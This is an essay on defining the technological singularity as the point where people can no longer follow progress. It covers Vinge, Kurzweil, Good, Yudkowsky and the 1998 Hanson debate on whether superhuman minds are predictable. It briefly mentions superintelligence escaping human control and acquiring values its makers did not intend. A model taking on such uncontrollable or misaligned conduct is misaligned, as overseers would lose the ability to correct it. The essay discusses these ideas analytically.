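# Defining the singularity as the point where humans can no longer keep up

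## What does it mean to say that people can no longer keep up?

The technological singularity is a supposed future transformation of human life by technology, in most accounts by artificial intelligence (AI). The term spread from science fiction into computing and futurism after the early 1980s, and its users have never agreed on what it means. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including exponential growth, machines that improve themselves, the arrival of a superhuman intellect and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.

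Most definitions of the singularity concern machines or economies. Others concern people, and place the singularity at the point when humans can no longer follow, predict or understand technical progress. These "keep-up definitions" are easy to state, and they appeal to a feeling that many people already have about their own devices. But a person can keep up with technology in one sense and be far behind in another, and the writers who developed the idea over half a century did not all have the same sense in mind.

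### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's definition

Histories of the term usually begin with a sentence from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir Stanislaw Ulam wrote after the death of his friend, a mathematician and a founder of game theory and computer science. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be heading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

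That is weak evidence. Ulam paraphrases, gives no date and leaves it unclear which speaker supplied the word "singularity". When Ulam (1957) sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he explained that he had a deadline and had written it "in haste". The remark also doesn't mention understanding. Just before it, Ulam records von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the remark may only have been about a change in what humans care about.

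The phrase "essential singularity" may be a mathematical pun. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. On the next page Ulam likens von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. That technique cannot carry a function through an essential singularity. If either man intended the pun, the remark was about the limits of forecasting, but this is a guess based on two phrases in a hurried memoir.

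Von Neumann did complain elsewhere about keeping up, but he was describing a more modest problem that did not involve machines. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, deplored the fact that nobody, it seemed, could still know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth.

In a 1965 passage that organism.earth reproduces, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence, Good wrote, "would be left far behind".

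Good used "left far behind" to describe a gap in ability that would result from the explosion, not to define the explosion as the point where people can no longer keep up. People might still understand whatever the machine chose to explain to them, and Good seems to have counted on this. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vernor Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage at greater length, including a proviso that shorter versions drop: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This would help only if we could understand what it told us.

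Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". This troubled him as a novelist, because a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

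His fiction of the next few years turned this idea into a plot, which Brand (1999) retells in *The Singularity*. A few characters who have been cut off from time for a while return to find that humanity has vanished. As far as they can reconstruct, innovations that once took years had been arriving in months and then in days, and then the record stops. They call what happened the singularity. They explain that "extrapolation breaks down" at that point, and that the models needed to replace it are beyond their intelligence.

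The earliest of the dictionary's quotations to use the words "keep up" comes from a story by M. Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of *Analog* magazine. A character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits Vinge but mentions only the speed of change, not the superhuman intelligence in Vinge's account.

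Vinge would probably have objected to defining the singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up. His 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium contains the best-known image of that idea, "an opaque wall across the future", but the image describes what science-fiction writers felt. Earlier in the paper, he defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Such a society would have failed to keep up in one sense, but Vinge held that this would not be the singularity.

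Vinge made the same distinction twice more. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, he took von Neumann to have meant progress so advanced that the situation became unknowable, and called this "not quite the same thing" as his own idea. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed "incomprehensibly complex and rapid" progress, with a reference to Ulam, among things to compare the singularity with. He thought the closest analogy on the list was the rise of humankind among the animals. The view that von Neumann predicted incomprehensible progress therefore owes more to Vinge than to Ulam's sentence, and Vinge himself treated incomprehension as an effect of the singularity.

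The American inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity by one of its effects, that people can no longer keep up. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that machine intelligence will match human intelligence within a quarter century and then pass it. Tiny robots in the body and brain will merge people with their technology. He calls this "just the precursor". Machine intelligence will then get access to its own design and revise it in faster and faster cycles, until technical progress is so quick that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it". This point, he writes, "will mark the Singularity", and he dates it to 2045. The word "unenhanced" matters because Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines.

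In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil first defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition doesn't mention anyone failing to keep up. Some pages later he asks whether there is a point at which humans are "unable to think fast enough to keep up", and answers, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." He also reports an objection to his forecasts, that acceleration must stop because it would eventually become too fast for humans to follow. Kurzweil agrees that humans would fall behind, but he treats this as the sign that the singularity has come and argues that acceleration will continue because machines will carry on the work.

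He has since used different wording. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a later version in which nobody falls behind, because people in 2045 will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created.

### A singularity is not a horizon

"Singularity" was a mathematical term first. In Kurzweil's example, y = 1/x, y grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at x = 0, so that point is a singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name of the technological singularity to this kind of breakdown, with the rate of progress as the function that grows toward infinity.

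Exponential growth, however, never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it is always finite. To reach infinity in a finite time, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Kurzweil concedes that his growth rates "will still be finite" and only look vertical to people without enhancement. Sandberg includes infinite progress among the nine meanings but notes that few people, if any, find it plausible.

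In physics a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime, but no strict definition satisfies everyone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). The most widely accepted criterion involves a path that ends, so that a traveler on it would "run out of world" after a finite time. Some measure of the strength of gravity may increase without limit along the way. "A quantity becomes infinite" is therefore only a fair first approximation of what physicists mean.

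An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, the region from which nothing escapes, not even light, so an observer outside cannot see past it. Nothing has to be infinite there. Kurzweil points out that the horizon has a finite size and that forces are finite anywhere someone could measure them. The physics textbook LibreTexts explains that an observer who falls in with the collapsing matter passes through the horizon in a finite time and finds a gravitational field of zero throughout. What a horizon hides depends on where the observer is. Observers disagree even about where the matter is "right now", though they all agree on the curvature of spacetime.

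Keep-up definitions use the word "singularity" for what is closer to a horizon, a limit on what a certain kind of observer can see or follow. They don't require any quantity to become infinite. The mixture goes back to 1983, when Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". That describes the singularity, but his point was that nobody could see into the transition, and in a black hole it is the horizon that blocks the view. The mixture is partly excusable, since the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Brand quotes, wrote that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge had become more careful by his 2005 talk. He took from mathematics only the loss of some regularity, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics a change of rules, with less knowable on the far side. Kurzweil, in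 his questions and answers, directly compares the difficulty of looking ahead to the difficulty of seeing past an event horizon, which is a better fit.

Even the better image, a black hole's horizon, misleads in two ways. A black hole hides its contents, whereas a technology that had outrun human understanding would be in plain view, on sale and described in journals. People would be like a beginner watching a chess game between masters, who can see every piece but can't follow the play. The image also suggests a sharp boundary, but understanding declines gradually. Kurzweil finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond his own horizon, while nobody outside a black hole can see past its horizon at all.

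### The three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted talk about the singularity into three schools of thought. He gave each a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
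| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence climbs quickly to superhuman heights | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

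Yudkowsky thinks the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong claims of both other schools. The strong version of Event Horizon rules out any such description, and under the strong version of Intelligence Explosion, progress would by then have outpaced the old trend.

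The keep-up definition draws most heavily on Event Horizon, from which it takes the idea of a limit in the human mind. It takes the notion of pace from Accelerating Change. Kurzweil's version also runs on the engine of the Intelligence Explosion, since the thing that people fail to follow is a cycle of machines redesigning themselves. The definition can do without any of the strong claims. People might lose track of a technology that advanced in fits and starts, involved no superintelligence, and moved in a direction that everyone could see coming. (Whether a future made by smarter minds really would be impossible to predict is a dispute of its own.)

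Kurzweil's dates nonetheless lead to the conflict that Yudkowsky describes. He expects machines to match people by about 2030 and puts the singularity at 2045. He gets the fifteen-year gap by extending a smooth curve through a period when machines are already smarter than their makers. Someone who believes in the strong Intelligence Explosion would expect a much shorter gap.

Yudkowsky also criticized people who defined the singularity as the moment when technological development is fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, since nothing seemed to follow from it. The same objection applies to keep-up definitions, which ought to say what happens once people can no longer follow technical progress. Vinge does this for his own version, describing the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Kurzweil's questions and answers give the inability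 to keep up as the marker, then move on to the date and the name without saying what follows from it.

### Predicting, understanding, contributing, adapting

"Follow", "keep up", "beyond our understanding" and "left far behind" are not synonyms. Between them they cover at least four abilities.

The first is predicting what comes next, before it exists. Vinge worried about this as a novelist. Sandberg calls it the "prediction horizon", and of the nine meanings he lists, it is the closest to a keep-up definition.

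People can understand a development that they failed to predict. A chemist who didn't foresee a new catalyst may still understand it after an afternoon of reading the paper. Vinge makes a stronger claim when he describes a world "far beyond our understanding", because there an afternoon of reading would not be enough to understand what had appeared.

Keeping up can mean contributing. Good had this sense in mind when he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Vinge likewise gave as his reason, in the 2001 interview, that "the creative impetus would not be from us". In this sense, people stop keeping up once they contribute nothing the machines could not have done alone, even if they understand and enjoy every step.

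The fourth and last meaning of keeping up is adapting life and institutions to what has appeared, which is closest to the ordinary complaint that people can't keep up. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Humanity*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Lasrick quotes the engineering professor Brad Allenby as saying that technology used to change slowly enough for people's psychology, societies and institutions to adjust. Stiegler's character, who is overwhelmed by the effort of adapting, is another example. In 1993 Vinge wrote that one symptom of an approaching singularity was that radical ideas were becoming commonplace faster. Ideas that once took decades to spread through the culture now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If he was right, people would for a while seem to be adapting better as the singularity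 came closer.

People can keep up with a mobile phone in some of the four senses but not others. An owner may have adapted to it completely, using it to bank, navigate and run a family's week, with no idea how it finds a signal. The engineer who designed the antenna contributed to that part and understands it, but quite possibly could not explain the camera's image processor a few millimeters away. Neither of them could have said in 2005 which wireless standard would win. Kurzweil gives this as an example of something nobody can predict reliably, naming Wimax, CDMA and 3G, but he insists that the overall power and price of computing follow a dependable curve. Being able to predict the broad trend is therefore different from being able to predict a particular device.

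The four would probably not fail at the same time either. If AI differed from us only in speed, people should lose the ability to contribute well before they lose the ability to understand, because following a finished piece of work usually takes much less time than producing it. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. Considering only their speed, each would do about 2.7 years of work in a day. No ordinary scientist could contribute at that rate. But if a result that takes years to find takes a day to read, a large enough community of readers might follow much of the research by dividing the papers among themselves.

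Vinge's 1993 paper makes a distinction about intelligence that Kurzweil's sentence lacks. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind that differs in more than speed. Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight". People would fall behind a merely fast mind, but if the machines stopped for a century, human readers could work through the backlog and catch up. No pause, however long, would let them catch up with a strongly superhuman mind. Kurzweil's words "so fast that" describe the first problem, but Vinge's deeper worry is the second.

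### The blanks that any version must fill

Anyone who asserts that people can no longer keep up has left at least five things to specify.

- Which people? Good set the bar at the cleverest person alive. Other writers say "we" or "us", which could mean the average adult, the specialists in one field, or all of humanity pooling what its members know. Brand imagined a world "comprehensible only to those near the leading edges of technology", in which some people have lost the thread and others have not.
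- Which technology? It might be the whole of it, or a single field such as chip design, or only the research that makes AI systems better.
- What must the people be able to do? They might have to predict, understand, contribute or adapt, and a claim about one of these is not evidence for another.
- How soon? Following progress as it happens is a much harder standard than catching up within a year, and catching up eventually is easier still.
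- With what aids? A mathematician with a pencil, one with a search engine and one with an AI assistant will give three different results.

The last blank has caused the most argument. *Augmentation* means raising human mental ability by tools, AI assistance, brain implants or biology. Vinge called it intelligence amplification, and two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993 involve enhancing people: computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. In his 2005 talk he hoped that amplification would let researchers "keep up as events slide closer and closer to the edge". An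 *unenhanced human* is a person without such aids, but by Vinge's standard hardly any working scientist has been unenhanced for decades. Kurzweil's definition depends on the term, but the sentence that uses it does not say which aids disqualify a person.

With the blanks filled, the claim becomes an *operational definition*, one that states which observation would settle whether the term applies. In an invented example, the singularity has reached chip design when no team of working chip designers, using search engines and ordinary design software but no AI assistant, can explain how a newly released processor works within a year of its release. Every choice in that definition is open to dispute, and the one-year limit and the ban on assistants are arbitrary, but someone could assemble the team and find out. Replacing "explain" with "improve on", or allowing the assistant, may change the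 answer for the same processor.

Kurzweil's sentence fills in only one blank, the aids, and only loosely. "Technical progress" could mean all of it or the leading edge, "follow" could mean at least two of the four abilities, and there is no deadline. His date of 2045 does not help, because it is based on the power of the machines and not on anyone's ability to follow them. He predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Those machines could arrive in 2045 with specialists still able to explain them, or people could become unable to follow much weaker machines decades earlier.

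## Is a future made by smarter minds impossible to predict?

Prediction is the only sense of "keeping up" for which there is an argument that humans must eventually fail. The argument has four steps.

1. Technology will produce minds smarter than any human.
2. From then on, the decisions of those minds will shape the future more than anyone else's.
3. To know what a mind will decide, you must be at least as smart as that mind.
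4. Nobody alive is that smart, so nobody alive can know what the future holds after such minds appear.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is usually supported with an example from chess. When Yudkowsky set out Vinge's position for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wrote that to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, would move, you must play at its level. If an ordinary player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did by making the move it would make in each position. Since she can't play that well, she can't always predict its moves.

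Vinge ran into the same difficulty early in his career, because a novelist who calls a character a genius also has to come up with the genius's ideas. Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, quotes Vinge's account in its entry *Vingean uncertainty*. He never wrote the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have followed the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

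The chess argument is sound, but it has two exceptions. First, the limit applies only to people working "without machine aid", as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* puts it. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running the copy. This is little help with a superhuman mind, because the mind must already exist before anyone can run a copy of it. Second, the limit doesn't apply to a game so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as tic-tac-toe, where no intelligence can surprise a careful adult.

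Vinge makes a larger claim when he compares humans to goldfish. In the economist Robin Hanson's summary, humans are to their successors as goldfish are to humans, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. A weak chess player who failed to foresee a move can often see afterward why it was good, but a goldfish can't understand what humans do even after they have done it. If the comparison is apt, people will lose the ability to understand events as well as the ability to predict them. But the analogy assumes the point in dispute, that the gap between our successors and us will resemble the gap between us and goldfish.

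### Knowing who will win

The standard reply accepts the third step and denies the fourth. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves because they wanted it to play better than they could, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital calls this "Vingean uncertainty", in which an observer of a very intelligent program becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

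A thought experiment in the same entry shows that these are two kinds of knowledge. Suppose that on every turn you must give a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 percent, which is vague but not wrong. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

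If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered and you can expect to win sooner, but the same move from Deep Blue should make you less confident in your position. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so an unlikely choice suggests that it has found something better than the best move you could see. Your belief that Deep Blue is good at winning therefore contains information that your move-by-move forecasts leave out. People have this gap because, unlike a reasoner with unlimited computing power, they can't work out the whole game from the individual moves.

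Some prediction is possible even when nobody knows a smarter mind's goal. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which people find a giant alien machine. They might recognize superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so an observer can be surer of a smart agent's methods than of its purpose.

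This refutes the claim that people can know nothing about smarter minds, but it doesn't show that they can know much, because chess is an unusually easy case. The programmers chose Deep Blue's goal, and the rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw. The prediction "it will win" also leaves out most of what happens in the game, such as how long it lasts and which pieces are captured. People living alongside a smarter mind would care a great deal about the equivalent details.

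*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a related limit. To a novice, a strong chess program is "uncontainable" on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. In the wider world the novice can contain it easily, because the program is narrow and won't reach out and upset the pieces. If a mind outdid people in every domain, there would be no domain in which they could be sure of what it couldn't do.

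### The exchange of 1998

Vinge's critics had raised many of these points years earlier. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that conversations about the singularity covered too many ideas for any one to be examined closely, so in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered each of them. A two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

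In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. Vinge noticed that these commentators were more willing to accept that such machines were possible, and that they most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three things that people call the singularity. "Verticality" is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of his definition. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described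 wrongly. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't talk past one another. If the singularity is defined as the point where humans can no longer predict what comes next, there would be no singularity as long as they still could, however fast and superhuman the machines became.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had included unpredictability in the definition, because it tended "to create a mental block". He pointed out that this is a strong claim, since it means that we cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that we know little now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help. This is a good reason to be careful with the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

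In his better argument, Bostrom listed things he thought people could predict. A superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, people could use economics to predict something about their behavior. Most ambitiously, he suggested that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it and have the power to reshape the world to suit them. Forecasters would then need to guess only which values the makers would hold. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because each plausible set of values would put history on a track toward its own end state.

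The track hypothesis and the chess reply both predict a result from a known goal and great competence, so both are weak if the goal is uncertain. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but he treated this as a serious mistake that its makers could avoid. Much of the later worry about AI is that the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. He also conceded that knowing the values might not reveal much. If the goal were to maximize pleasure, people might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or to imagine what the resulting experiences would feel like. In that last sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

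Hanson objected that the goldfish comparison assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought the important division was between minds that can reason abstractly and minds that can't. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and narrow ones. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans already have general reasoning, so we should be able to grasp the nature of minds more capable than ours, even if this takes concepts that nobody has invented yet. Hanson gave quantum computers as an example of something very strange that people had learned a lot about within a few years. He added that groups understand things that no single member does, so humanity isn't limited to what one brain can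 understand. He wrote that our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at an "opaque wall".

The writer Kevin Kelly later took the objection to the ladder further, arguing on his blog The Technium that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. This goes too far, because Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at chess in a clear sense, and a machine could be better than people at many things, or at all of them, without anyone combining those abilities into a single score.

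Hanson's argument is stronger, but it shows less than he wanted. Generality means that a mind can understand something in principle, given enough time and memory. With the right software, a slow computer can in principle run any program that a fast one can, but nobody will see the result if it takes a thousand years. People who needed centuries of study to understand a smarter mind would be more capable than goldfish, but they still wouldn't be keeping up. Understanding the general nature of a mind is also different from knowing what it will do next. Psychologists understand a lot about people in general, but they can't predict what a stranger will do this afternoon.

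In a post to the list, Hal Finney (1998) considered a version of the comparison that uses insects. He granted that insects probably don't understand anything, but argued that their simple, built-in model of the world often works when they meet a human. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal and flies away, which is sensible, since some people are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived around humans. They predict none of the richness of human life, but they get the few things that matter to them right. Finney thought people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

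The example supports Finney's conclusion, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The butterfly's model covers a hand reaching out, but not pesticide or a plow turning its meadow into a wheat field. Natural selection also produced insects' models over a very large number of generations by killing the insects with worse ones, and we overlook the species whose models failed completely because they are extinct. People meeting a superior intelligence for the first time would not have gone through such selection.

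Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, argued that a future can be predictable without being certain. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability. A future is completely unpredictable only if we have to treat every possibility as equally likely. By that standard, ruling something out counts as a prediction, and physics and mathematics rule out a good deal. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no mind, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can learn more about the limits of future technology just by working out what present theories imply.

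Nielsen's example from computer science is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Theorists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently, and that even modestly sized cases can't be solved in practice. (He said the same of quantum computers, but nobody had proved that.) A theorem like that applies to a superintelligence too. A limit that most experts believe in but haven't proved is less certain to hold, and Nielsen complained that almost none of the central questions about which problems computers can solve efficiently had been settled.

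Nielsen's limits don't quite contradict Unpredictability as Bostrom defined it, since that definition already made an exception for physics. They also leave out what people most want to know. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting". He was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, and forecasters already do badly with existing ones.

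Other commentators, including Alexander Chislenko and Damien Sullivan, raised the separate point that people might become smarter themselves.

### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Vinge had once suggested (or had a character suggest, he wasn't sure) that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals would stay out of reach, and Vinge conceded this.

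He replied to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way. His intuition still favored the strong version of unknowability. But over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible to take a more level-headed view, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in a human mind is hidden from its owner, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind, but with a vastly larger hidden part. It would look "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". People could presumably talk with such a creature, but it might be no better at explaining where its ideas came from than a person is at explaining how he recognizes a face.

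Vinge defended only a mild form of the singularity idea, which he considered "still very credible". It holds that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years, and that once it existed, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Unlike the "opaque wall", the second statement is about understanding and compares the future with the past. Near the end of the discussion, Vinge explained that he expected a change about as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Chimpanzees can learn to anticipate a good deal of what their keepers do, so a person in the chimpanzee's position would have lost much less of the ability to predict than one in the goldfish's.

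On September 7, the second day of the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he didn't literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Vinge's new phrase was hard to object to, since most thoughtful people would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might reach a state we could barely imagine. Vinge's timing was radical, because he expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. In his 1993 essay, he had written that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind this timing.

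On September 16 Vinge repeated his two statements and added that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. "O.K. Uncle", Hanson answered, conceding that his attempt at a focused debate had failed. He now thought Vinge used "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept, and Vinge wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

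In a message that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky had already called Vinge's idea correct but too abstract, and said that a debate needed a specific model with assumptions people could challenge. When Hanson objected that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid a subject that means something different to everyone, Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

Hanson's verdict seems a little harsh. "Qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past" is a substantive claim that could turn out to be false. If superhuman machines produced a new physics, and physicists absorbed it about as quickly as an earlier generation absorbed quantum mechanics, Vinge would have been wrong. But he offered no way to tell a qualitative difference from a large difference in degree, so he could have answered almost any example by saying that the real change was still to come.

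The 1998 exchange is evidence against using prediction as the ability that defines whether humans can keep up. The only part of the argument that holds up is the narrow point from chess that people can't predict the exact choices of a mind that is better than they are at the task. People have always lived with that limit, because some have always been cleverer than others, and Deep Blue's opponents faced it in the 1990s without anyone calling it a singularity. The only other limit is Hanson's fog, which has no clear edge that could be given a date. Failing to predict something also doesn't show that a superior mind is behind it, since nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

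Vinge's milder claim, that future advances will be less understandable than past ones, avoids these problems because it is about understanding. But supporting it requires knowing how well people understood past advances, how many people did, and how long it took them. Nobody in the 1998 discussion tried to find this out.

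## Does the definition leave out people who enhance themselves?

Most versions of the claim that people will fall behind technology assume that technology speeds up while people stay the same. Several of the commentators who answered Hanson's invitation in 1998 expected people to change too, and thought this made the claim look much weaker.

### Watching progress while standing still

Damien Sullivan made the point most directly, suggesting that much of the singularity's strangeness comes from imagining yourself "watching progress while standing still". His extreme case was a chimpanzee that stays a chimpanzee while Cro-Magnon humans drive it to extinction. He also mentioned isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society, and people who feel swamped by the twentieth century. In each case the change comes from outside and the observer meets it with old ideas. People at the cutting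 edge, by contrast, cause the change or follow it closely, and they keep revising their models of the world. Sullivan took the singularity to mean that even these people could not follow events as they happened, and he found that "unsupported and implausible".

He thought so partly because a person seems able to act as a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A superior mind might think faster, or hold ideas with too many parts for a human memory, but Sullivan compared that to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. Speed was the weak point of Hanson's similar argument. But tools are good at supplying speed and memory, so if people lack only those, augmentation could close the gap.

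Sullivan believed that the rest of the human race could keep up too, though possibly only with much better education. He had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, and he remembered with horror the years his school spent repeating addition.

Alexander Chislenko wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "concept horizon", because a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". At sea, each ship has its own horizon, a lookout on a taller mast sees farther, and no ship ever reaches it. Chislenko expected progress to continue to outpace what "non-augmented humans" could analyze or take part in, and he thought most people were already unable to keep up. But he also thought that research conglomerates might come to understand and predict the whole system better than anyone had before them. The same year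 could therefore be beyond one observer's horizon but within another's.

Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of using technology to go beyond human limits, also changed the comparison, setting the superhuman machine beside "billions of augmented humans increasingly integrated with technology", working in corporations that linked their minds together. He argued that even a greatly advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference next to them, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, in which case it could spread quickly.

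Four years later, More returned to the subject in a published exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), which discusses two kinds of prediction horizon, one fixed to a date and one that moves. As progress accelerates, More says, people see fewer years ahead, but the horizon also moves further out as they advance. Suppose that forecasters in 2000 can see 30 years ahead and forecasters in 2020 can see only 20. The horizon has still moved from 2030 to 2040. It would stay at 2030 only if foresight shrank by a full year every year, so that forecasters in 2020 could see just ten years ahead. Evidence that the future is getting harder to predict is therefore not evidence for a fixed horizon, which is a much more specific prediction.

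### Do the enhanced count as human?

These arguments create a dilemma for the keep-up definition. If enhanced people count as human, humans may always keep up and the singularity may never come, because each new technology can arrive with new tools for following it. Kurzweil came close to accepting this in the 2002 exchange. He wrote that enhancement would increase "our capacity to understand change", so changes that people could not follow today might be comprehensible when they came. He thought it fair to say that at any time someone would be able to understand them, even if that someone was a superintelligence.

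If enhanced people do not count, the definition covers only those who refuse the tools or can't get them. They will probably fall behind, but people on foot also fell behind the railways, and nobody concludes from this that humanity can no longer keep up with its transport. If everyone accepted enhancement, the definition would apply to nobody.

Vinge's own position avoids the dilemma because he counted enhancing people as one of the routes to the singularity. Someone whose amplified intelligence passed the human level would be the superhuman mind he was waiting for, whether or not anyone was left behind. This doesn't help a definition based on whether humans can keep up. Vinge replied to Sullivan in 1998, but he discussed only whether superhumans could discover first causes or compute with infinite numbers, and did not answer the point about standing still.

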